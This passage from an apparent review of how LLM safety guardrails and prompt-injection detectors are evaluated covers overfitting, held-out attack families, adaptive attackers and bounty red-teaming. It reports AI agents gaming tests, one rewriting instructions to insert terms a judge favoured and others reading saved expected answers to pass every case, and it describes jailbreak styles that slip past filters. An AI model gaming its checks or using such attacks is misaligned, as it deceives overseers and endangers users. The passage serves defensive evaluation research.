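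| Weight each example by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight it by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the remedies comes close to closing the gap. The sixth changed little, since the original probe already balanced the two classes overall. The second is the most informative. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), but deleting the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of injections and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also identifies its attacks. For example, an injection in a tool's reply looks like a tool's reply, and a probe that ignored this would lose useful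 information.

A leave-one-dataset-out test can still be too easy if two datasets resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of plain harmful requests. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their prompts, but when he left out all the plain harmful requests together, it caught only 44.6%. He also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. These were all harmless prompts, so the probe was sometimes tested on harmless prompts it had been trained on, even when their dataset was left out.

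### Ten guardrails on newly written prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Every guardrail was less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the published prompts, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

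The new set also has a smaller share of harmless prompts, which lowers accuracy even without overfitting. About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that approved everything would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, a fall of 31 points. Catch rates avoid this problem because they count only harmful prompts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Young's published totals, and their ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

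| Guardrail | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Catch rate, published | Catch rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's accuracy fell 26 points, but its catch rate hardly changed, so the different mix of prompts explains nearly all of the drop. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, did catch far fewer of the new attacks.

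Even that doesn't show that they had memorised the published prompts. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and says this may have favoured styles of attack he expected to succeed. More than half of them (75 of 145) present a harmful request as research or ordinary business, so the results depend heavily on these two kinds of disguise. Some labels are also debatable. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a filter could reasonably allow it. Qwen3Guard's fall is far larger than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set, but that margin doesn't account for any of these problems.

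A better test of memorisation would use new prompts written in the same styles and proportions as the published ones. If a guardrail did much worse on those, the likely reason would be familiarity with the published prompts. If it did worse only on a new style, its training had probably not covered that style.

### Choosing the best-scoring version

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which would catch 80% of attacks in the long run, and tests them on 500 attacks. The standard error of each measured catch rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. If the results vary independently, the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or 83.3%. The developer picks that version and reports a gain of 3.3 points, but the version will still catch only 80% of new attacks.

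| Equally good versions tried | False gain with 500 attacks | False gain with 5,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |

The false gain is usually smaller in practice, because a developer tests all the versions on the same attacks and the versions miss many of the same ones. If the correlation between the versions' results is ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it would be about 1.7 points for 20 versions and 500 attacks. If some versions really are better, a developer who chooses by score will tend to find them, but the winner's score will still be somewhat too high. The developer can correct this by testing the winner on a second set of attacks.

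Cunningham and colleagues chose their weights using their test attacks. This is a mild case of fitting a filter to its test corpus, because they adjusted only one number for each pair of classifiers. Red-teamers then made new attacks on the finished system, so the evidence for the system doesn't depend on the inflated score.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a larger effect in systems where one language model rewrites instructions and another judges the results. After Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on 15 software directories, its ratings matched the reference ratings for 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the judge's ratings matched for 51.9% with the tuned instructions, only three directories more than with the original instructions.

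The fall has more than one possible cause. Twelve matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 52%, so the first figure was imprecise. Senior engineers rated those 15 directories, but a language model tuned to imitate the engineers rated the other 39, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the reference ratings. In either case, the 80% did not reliably predict how well the judge would do elsewhere.

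Developers can also overfit by searching through settings automatically. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter modes around an open model. He scored each on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts from public benchmarks. In a faster search, he tried 24 combinations on ten prompts from each benchmark, then scored the best five on the full sets. Both searches found similar settings, but they used the same benchmarks, and he did not test the best settings on anything else.

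With sets this small, a combination can easily score best by chance. Adding the filter without any safety instructions reduced successful malware requests from 48% to 38%, a difference of five prompts. If 48 combinations were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would on average appear about 16 points better than the rest.

The score was also flawed because the classifier that did the filtering also graded the results. In one mode, the system replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, but the classifier still counted 90% of jailbreaks as successful. Since it reads the prompt together with the answer, it was probably reacting to the prompt and counting refusals as harmful. A search guided by such a score can select settings that improve the score without improving safety.

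### Writing rules from the failures

Suppose a filter catches 800 of 1,000 test attacks. The developer reads the other 200 and writes rules that catch 150 of them, which raises the catch rate on this set to 95%. If the rules are so specific that they catch only a tenth of the future attacks that the old filter would miss, the true catch rate is 82%. Searching the training data for duplicates of test prompts would not reveal this gap, because the training data contains none.

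This conflicts with the earlier advice to read every attack that a new version stops catching. That advice still holds, but attacks the developer has read belong with the development data, and the developer can test whether the resulting fix works more widely only on attacks they have not read. A developer therefore needs one set of attacks to read and another for which they see only the filter's score.

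Automated development has the same problem. In one of Wahi's systems, explanations containing certain terms scored better with the judge, and the model that rewrote the agent's instructions learned to require those terms in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts. In another case, a software fault had reversed some of the labels, so contracts without required tax clauses counted as compliant, and the rewriting model therefore deleted the correct rule about those clauses. A person who trusts a mislabelled test prompt could damage a filter in the same way.

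### Removing near-duplicates

A developer can remove copies from the test set by standardising spacing and capitals, then comparing the test prompts with the training data. To find paraphrases, they can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and remove test prompts that are very close to a training prompt. A stricter cutoff removes more paraphrases, but also more ordinary attacks that happen to resemble something in the training data. If the developer generated attacks from templates, all variants of a template should go in either the training data or the test set.

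Removing duplicates does not stop a filter from recognising a dataset by its layout. Fomin found no attack that appeared in more than one of his datasets, yet the gap between the two kinds of test was large. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates and also test on unseen datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation, called Gate AI, that removes duplicates across datasets, sets one threshold at a low false-positive rate and then tests on datasets left out of training.

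### Sealed test sets

A test set is sealed if the people and programs that build the filter cannot read it. The developer submits a filter with its threshold already set, and someone else runs the test and returns the score. Wahi splits the test cases once at the start, tells the models that rewrite the instructions nothing about the held-out cases, and returns only the overall pass rate after each round.

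The separation has to be physical as well as a matter of policy. In Wahi's early tests, agents that could read files found saved results containing the expected answers and passed all 47 cases. Without access to files, the same system passed 32. One of the 47 cases had an expected answer that no honest analysis would produce, so the agents' success on it revealed the leak. Wahi now plants such canary cases deliberately. A tester could do the same for a filter by labelling a few ordinary requests as attacks and leaving them out of the score. If the filter flags most of them but hardly any other harmless requests, it has probably seen the labels.

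Sealed sets are often too small to show much. In Wahi's largest suite, one round of rewriting raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi regards this as the study's best evidence of general improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test typically changed the result by up to one case. Sealing also makes wrong labels harder to find, so someone independent of the developer should read the set and correct any wrong labels before the first test.

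### Limiting what each test reveals

Even a score reveals some information about a sealed test set. If a developer tries 100 random changes that have no real effect, about half will raise the score slightly by chance. Combining all of those changes can produce a large gain in the score, although the combination doesn't help the filter catch new attacks. This is adaptive overfitting, in which earlier scores influence what the developer tests next.

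For k versions that the developer has fixed in advance and tests on n attacks, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard bound:

chance that any measured rate is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

If the developer can change the filter after each result, k must count every version that any sequence of results could have led to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of counting to show why shorter answers are safer. The table applies it to ten tests on 5,000 attacks. The last column is the margin of error that the bound guarantees with 95% confidence.

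| What the developer learns after each test | Versions to count | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten are finished | 10 | 2.4 points |
| Only whether the version passed | 1,023 | 3.3 points |
| The exact number of attacks caught | about 2 × 10³³ | 9.0 points |

These are worst-case limits, and actual errors will usually be much smaller. But a developer who needs only a decision on each version loses little by asking for a pass or fail result.

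Dwork and colleagues also propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which compares a version's result on the training data with its result on the sealed data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ, which is a sign of overfitting, the developer gets a figure with random noise added. The number of questions this method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, but the number of times it can catch overfitting grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the second limit as a weakness and proposes a method that gives only yes-or-no answers.

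Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a fixed step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best filter so far misses 20% of attacks. If the next version misses 19.5%, the developer sees 20% again. If it misses 18.3%, the developer sees 18%. This keeps the developer from building on small improvements that are due to chance, but it also hides small improvements that are real.

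The Ladder's error grows much more slowly with the number of submissions than an ordinary leaderboard's, but its guarantee is weak for test sets of realistic size. With 5,000 attacks and 20 versions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 18 points even with a well-chosen step. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Several teams in one company would have the same effect if they shared their results.

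Overfitting by repeated testing is also less common than one might expect from the theory. Blum and Hardt found little of it in the submissions to a real competition on the website Kaggle, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the ordinary one. A developer with a few dozen versions probably just needs to count the tests, get only a pass or fail from each, and save one unused set of attacks for the final version.

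### Test data newer than the filter

A filter cannot have trained on attacks that did not exist when its training ended. Liu used this fact to test a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release. The judge caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate, a result that copied test data cannot explain. Such a test depends on when the attacks were written rather than the benchmark's release date, because a new benchmark may consist of old prompts. Comparing two versions of a filter requires attacks newer than the training data of both.

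New attacks may also be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them does not prove that the filter had overfitted. Running the old version on the same attacks helps separate the two explanations. If both scores drop by about the same amount, the new attacks are probably harder. If the new version loses its lead over the old one, it had probably fitted the old test set.

The way a developer collects new attacks can also favour one version of the filter. If most of them got past the old filter while it was in service, the old filter will score close to zero on them, and almost any replacement will look like a large improvement. A fair set also needs attacks that people wrote or collected without knowing whether either filter would catch them.

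## Tests on attacks the developers had not seen

A new attack can range from a reworded version of a familiar jailbreak to an attack designed to get past the filter by someone who has studied it. The table lists five kinds of test, starting with the one that withholds least from the filter and its developers.

| Attacks in the test | What a pass shows | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
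| New wordings of a known attack | The filter does more than recognise exact text | Attacks that use another method |
| A family kept out of development | The filter also works on at least one unfamiliar method | Families unlike those in the training data or the test |
| Attacks by other authors | The result does not depend on the developer's own ideas about attacks | Attacks that those authors did not think of |
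| Attacks newer than the filter | The filter still works on what people have started using since | Attacks aimed at this particular filter |
| Attacks by people who respond to the filter | These attackers failed with the time and money they had | Attackers with more skill, time or money |

These kinds overlap. An attack posted after the filter is finished may be an old template with one sentence changed, so a developer who reports a test on new attacks should say how the attacks were new.

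### A defence written before the test

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured how much of a defence's effect remains as attacks become less familiar. They used Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. For a customer's message, the options might be positive, neutral and negative. An attacker who can write part of the text tries to make Laya choose the wrong option. Laya is not a safety filter, but the defences resemble parts of one. They include sanitisers, sets of rules that clean up the text before it reaches the model.

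A language model wrote and labelled the 566 items in the test set. Khan and P attacked each item in 67 ways and sorted the attacks into four build families, which the designer of a defence may look at, and nine held-out families. They wrote one sanitiser from the build families alone. Before producing any held-out results, they froze its code and recorded the code's digital fingerprint so that a later change would be detectable. They also wrote a second sanitiser before seeing any results, but with the held-out families in mind.

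The table shows attack success rates for a version of Laya that Khan and P fine-tuned. This version answers 87.1% of the items, about 493, correctly without an attack. Each rate is a share of those 493 or so items, averaged over the attacks in the row.

| Attacks | No sanitiser | Frozen sanitiser | Informed sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build: injected commands and labels | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
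| Build: character noise and filler text | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| Held out: new sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Held out: Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Held out: disguised commands | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Held out: altered or added options | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Held out: long added passages | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The frozen sanitiser reduced the success rate of the injected commands and labels by 72%, but reduced the new sentences' success rate by only 27%. These are relative cuts, which are easier to compare than the final rates because the new sentences were more effective to begin with. On the original version of Laya, the cuts were 82% and 26%, so the gap is not specific to one model. A developer who had tested only on the build families would have expected far more protection than the sanitiser gave.

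Knowing the held-out families apparently helped a lot. The informed sanitiser brought the new sentences down to 15.5% and almost eliminated the Unicode tricks, though some of this may come from its broader rules. But it was worse than the frozen sanitiser at stopping the original commands and labels, and it made long added passages more effective than with no sanitiser. Neither sanitiser noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on clean items.

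The frozen sanitiser's results may still somewhat overstate how well it works. Khan and P wrote all the attacks themselves, so they knew what the sanitiser would be tested on, though they tried not to use that knowledge. The new sentences also come from only 15 templates, five in each of three families.

Khan and P had more success with fine-tuning. They trained one model on copies of 761 examples altered with attacks from the build families only, and a control model on unaltered copies. Attacks using new sentences succeeded 33.4% of the time against the control and 3.4% against the model trained on attacks. But the success rate of Unicode tricks and held-out filler text fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%.

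This is probably because the held-out sentences are similar to those in the build families. Both work mainly by naming the option the attacker wants. A command that named no option steered the fine-tuned Laya to the attacker's choice on only 2.0% of items. Unicode tricks instead break up the words of the text. If a held-out family works the same way as one in the training data, the test is not much harder than a test on new wordings.

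### How many families a test needs

Results can vary widely among attack families. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a fast filter for prompts and tests it on three families that differ from its training data. At the default threshold, the filter caught all 60 prompts with meaningless text appended, all 100 encoded prompts, and none of the 60 prompts that break a request into structured parts. The overall catch rate of 73% therefore doesn't show how well the filter handles any one family.

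The filter caught 100% of the encoded prompts, but it decodes prompts before it classifies them, and without that step it caught only 7%. Its developers had therefore prepared for encoding, even if the classifier had not trained on it. The result shows that the decoding works, but it is not evidence that the classifier recognises an unfamiliar attack. With a threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.25, the filter caught every prompt in all three families. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many harmless requests also score above 0.03.

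More prompts from the same three families would not have made this test much more informative about a fourth. Suppose a developer could draw n families at random from all those that attackers use, and the filter did well on every one. The 95% upper limit on the share of families that it fails on would be

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 63% for 3 families, 26% for 10 and about 10% for 30. In practice the families are not chosen at random, because developers mostly use published attacks, which other developers have also used for training. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, which has 17 rounds, comes closer to giving a useful number, though some of his datasets are similar.

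A large test can also contain very few distinct questions. Sharma and colleagues measured a refusal rate above 95% in an automated test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts. All the attempts used techniques that had not been used to disguise the training examples, but they were all aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak collection, which apparently included these attempts. This probably made little difference to the result, because there were only two thresholds to set.

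### When adding one family weakens the others

When a filter fails on a held-out family, the obvious response is to add examples of that family. The developer then needs to retest the filter on the other families, and the earlier experiment in which Tehabsim and colleagues added suffix attacks to MTK's reference prompts shows why.

The test prompts differed from the references, but the published suffix attacks all make the same request and vary mainly in the suffix. The 100% catch rate on Llama 3 therefore shows only that the filter catches new wordings of a known attack. The results for the other eleven families show what else the change affected. The table gives the catch rates before any change, after the control replacement with ordinary harmful prompts, and after the replacement with suffix attacks. The last column in each half gives a range because Tehabsim and colleagues tried three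 versions of the suffix references.

| Underlying model | Suffix attacks: before | Control | Suffix references | Other eleven families: before | Control | Suffix references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 37.6–70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4–58.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7–76.2% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 42.1–49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 0.0–33.9% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5–13.8% |

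Each figure is an average over three reference banks. On Llama 2, the new references did not reduce detection of the other attack families compared with the control. They reduced it by about 3 to 6 percentage points on Llama 3 and by about 7 to 14 on Vicuna. On Mistral, all three versions made the detector worse at catching both suffix attacks and the other families.

A developer who checked only the suffix attacks would have counted Llama 3 and Vicuna as complete successes. The trade-off may well be worthwhile for Llama 3, since an attack family that always gets through is very useful to an attacker. Whether it is worthwhile for Vicuna is less clear and depends on which families attackers use.

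The losses are plausible because MTK scores a prompt by how the harmful and harmless references rank among those closest to it. Replacing a quarter of the harmful references can therefore change the score of every prompt. Other kinds of filter may be less affected.

### Attacks by other authors

Developers tend to test for the attacks they thought of while building the filter. Attacks written by someone else avoid this problem but reflect that person's assumptions. Of the 145 new prompts that Young wrote to test ten public guardrails, 28 present a harmful request as ordinary business. The best guardrail caught only a quarter of those 28. This is good evidence of a weakness, but it does not show how often real attackers would exploit it. Another author might also have chosen a disguise that the guardrails handle well.

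Young's prompts also changed the ranking. Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did best on them, with an accuracy of about 50% each. Young suggests they may be better choices for developers who expect new attacks. But they also wrongly flagged 36% and 34% of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard 8B, which did best on the published prompts. Because the guardrails' thresholds were not set to give the same false-positive rate, the new ranking does not show which one detects unfamiliar attacks best.

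Having several authors write attacks separately would help with the first problem. If a filter catches 90% of one author's attacks and 30% of another's, the developer learns that the result depends heavily on who wrote the test. A confidence interval calculated from a single author's prompts would not show this. Khan and P expect that held-out attack families written by another author would give different numbers from their own.

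### Attacks newer than the filter

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on later months without retraining it. Its miss rate on jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

The data are now old, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about current attacks. The method is still useful because it needs only attacks with known dates and an unchanged filter. The decline is also a reason to distrust a filter's launch results after some months, even if nobody has targeted that filter.

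The detector had never seen the attacks in this test, but many of them were not really new. For part of the collection, the researchers sampled jailbreaks from archived copies of a public website, choosing popular ones more often, so the same jailbreak could turn up month after month with a different harmful question. The miss rate on jailbreaks that first appeared after training could therefore be much higher than the 5.5% average. A developer who repeats this test should report the miss rate on those jailbreaks separately.

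Piet and colleagues also found that the detector could largely keep up with new jailbreaks by retraining every week on its own classifications, without new human labels. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. A second method tested whether a suspected jailbreak made a model answer other harmful questions, and it found some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed.

The study covers only manually written jailbreaks that work in a single message and can carry many different questions. It also assumes that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who had been testing prompts against it would have adapted them without waiting for the general style of jailbreaks to change.

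### Attackers who respond to the filter

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that many defences that had passed tests on fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. A fixed test measures the average success rate of a collection of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works and can keep trying.

Khan and P estimated how much this matters for Laya. They counted the attacker as successful on an item if any of the available held-out attacks worked. The table shows the results when the attacker has 1, 5, 10 or all 34 attacks to choose from.

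| Defence | 1 attack | 5 attacks | 10 attacks | 34 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Frozen sanitiser | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Informed sanitiser | 13.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the build families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning and informed sanitiser | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

The frozen sanitiser reduces the success rate by about a fifth with one attack per item, but makes almost no difference with 34. Fine-tuning appears very effective in the first column, but the attacker succeeds on more than half the items in the last column.

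If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the fine-tuned model, with p = 5.3% and k = 34, this gives 84%. The measured figure is 57.9% because the attempts are not independent, and some items resist nearly all the attacks. A developer therefore has to measure the risk from repeated attempts rather than calculate it from the average success rate.

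Khan and P's attacker is too strong in one way, since it always knows which attack will work. But it uses only ready-made attacks, and someone who wrote new ones in response to the model's answers could do better. A filter's developer can easily do the same calculation. If the test set contains several attacks for the same harmful request, the developer can report the share of requests for which at least one attack got through, alongside the ordinary catch rate.

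Developers can also adapt attacks to their own filter, which is worth doing but hard to do well enough. Khan and P cite earlier research that broke thirteen published defences whose authors had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

### Red teaming Anthropic's classifiers

Paying outsiders to defeat a filter tests it harder than any fixed collection of attacks does. Anthropic did this for the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, as Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total.

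None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six. Many of the most successful reports exploited the automatic grading rather than a weakness in the classifiers, so the attackers probably learned less than these figures suggest. The programme showed that a filter could withstand a large group of motivated attackers, but the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

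One reported attack that looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software fault that let the system keep sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault, which is a good reason to let red-teamers attack the complete system.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against other versions of the system. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with a response classifier as well. An improved set of classifiers lowered the rate further while refusing about 1.7% of traffic. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this result may not be representative, because the red-teamers had never attacked the improved set. Replaying recorded attacks does not show how attackers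 would adapt to a changed filter.

Cunningham and colleagues later ran their own red teaming on four systems. They counted a serious weakness whenever an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Guarded model | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries (95% interval) | One-sided p against the first system |
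|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 0.25 |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0.11 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0.15 |

The intervals and p-values come from exact calculations on the published counts. For the first and last systems, red-teamers found 14 weaknesses in 893,000 queries altogether. If both systems were equally weak, each of the 14 would have had a chance of 198/893, or 22.2%, of turning up in the last system's queries. The chance that at most one of them did is

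0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

Even if nothing had improved, a result this good would occur about one time in seven. Finding one more or one fewer weakness would also change the p-value a lot. It would have been 0.04 if the red-teamers had found none in the last system.

The evidence for improvement is slightly stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Together they had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.045 against the first system. However, the three systems differ from one another, and the result would not be significant in a two-sided test. All these calculations also treat queries as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it appears if one skilled person found several of the first system's 13 weaknesses.

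Settling the question would take a much larger programme. If the true rates were 18.7 and 5.1 per million, the test would need about a million queries for each system, according to the formula given earlier for comparing two low rates.

The conditions also changed between rounds. For the two cascades, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum bounty from $25,000 to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. They also gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which improved the quality of the reports. These changes probably made the later red-teamers more effective, so the counts probably understate how good the newer systems are. But they also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged some people from reporting them. The guarded models differ too, and a newer model may refuse more on its own.

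Even the number of queries counted depends partly on the filter. The researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. A filter that refuses less will leave more users below that threshold, even if they are equally determined to defeat it.

The time needed to find a weakness is no more conclusive here. The only serious weakness in the last system took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest successful attack on every other system took less time. But the quickest of 13 successful attacks will usually be faster than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong. Participants also reported their own hours.

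A fairer comparison would run the old and new systems at the same time, in front of the same model, with the same questions and rewards. The developer would randomly assign each red-teamer to one system without saying which. This would remove most of the differences between rounds, but the test would still need many queries.

The bounty programme also missed attacks that other people found. No participant found a jailbreak that by itself got answers to all eight questions from the first cascade in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

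## False-positive checks on harmless requests

Red teaming measures only how many attacks get through, so a filter that blocked everything would pass. A higher catch rate therefore doesn't show that a filter has improved unless the developer has also checked how often it blocks harmless requests.

Fomin tested Deepset's public prompt-injection detector, which caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. The first rate is only about 1.2 times the second, so a flag raises the odds that an input is an attack by about a fifth. On a service with a million exchanges a day, the detector would flag more than 800,000 harmless ones.

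An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate on one kind of request. With one judge prompt, Llama 3.1 8B caught 93% of Fomin's hidden injections but also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall. It flagged 40.6% of the harmless prompts from OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. An email assistant with this filter would be unusable, despite the much lower average.

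### What each kind of test set reveals

| Harmless requests | Examples | What they can reveal | How the labels go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Dolly, AlpacaEval | The filter flags far too much of everything | Researchers often accept the labels without checking them |
| Requests with alarming words | XSTest, OR-Bench, NotInject | The filter reacts to words and ignores their meaning | Some requests are ambiguous, or break one policy but not another |
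| Specialist fields | Medical answers, court cases | The filter mistakes unfamiliar vocabulary for an attack | A labeller without training in the field may not recognise a dangerous request |
| Unusual formats | Text inside JSON, a format for structured data | The filter reacts to layout | Reformatting can change what the text asks for |
| Real user traffic | WildChat, ToxicChat | How often the filter would block actual users | The traffic contains real attacks, and automatic labelling misses some |

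Most filters do well on ordinary instructions, so a low false-positive rate there is weak evidence that a filter will allow other harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused fewer than 1% of science, maths and programming questions. On XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous, the defences raised the model's refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. The model refused 12% of these prompts without a defence, so a developer who tests only the complete system could attribute the model's own refusals to the filter.

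XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts, included to expose a filter that lets everything through. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) warns that XSTest may have become too easy for the newest models. A successor described in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and marks the words in each that might cause a refusal. A second set covers longer conversations, which single prompts cannot represent.

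NotInject is a similar test for prompt injection, with 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words common in injections. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. This increase is more informative than the average because it suggests that the words themselves raise the score.

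ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject prompts, but *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 filters on prompts, reasoning and responses, finds that the ShieldGemma models wrongly flag safe content much more often than they miss unsafe content. A low false-positive rate on one harmless set therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. A filter can also get a low rate by flagging very little. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other detectors flagged 1 and 3. The paper attributes the lower counts to more permissive rules, since Llama Guard also stopped more attacks.

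The labels in these sets need checking too. *CourtGuard* (2026) predicts that most disputes over XSTest will come from ambiguous prompts and from policies with very broad categories, such as one that treats any question about a named person as a privacy violation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses only a hand-filtered subset of 962 OR-Bench prompts.

To build a harder set, it is safer to choose harmless prompts by their subject, without looking at how any filter responds to them. Collecting the "harmless" prompts that existing filters flag also collects attacks mislabelled as harmless. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the same effect in image recognition, where 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong in one test set had wrong labels. The effect isn't inevitable, since a well-known set of difficult images had no more wrong labels than usual.

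### Harmless requests about security

*PIDS-Bench* uses this approach to test prompt-injection detectors on 1,472 harmless requests that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models. Of these, 872 come from public collections of instructions and conversations, and the researchers wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. The table shows each detector's F1 on the main test set, from 0 to 100, and the share of each harmless group that it flagged at its default threshold.

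| Detector | F1 on main test set | Flagged: public collections | Flagged: written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the benchmark's data | 98.8 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained on the same data | 98.3 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-frequency model, trained on the same data | 96.6 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 90.4 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 56.9 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
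| Prompt Guard 2 | 53.9 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

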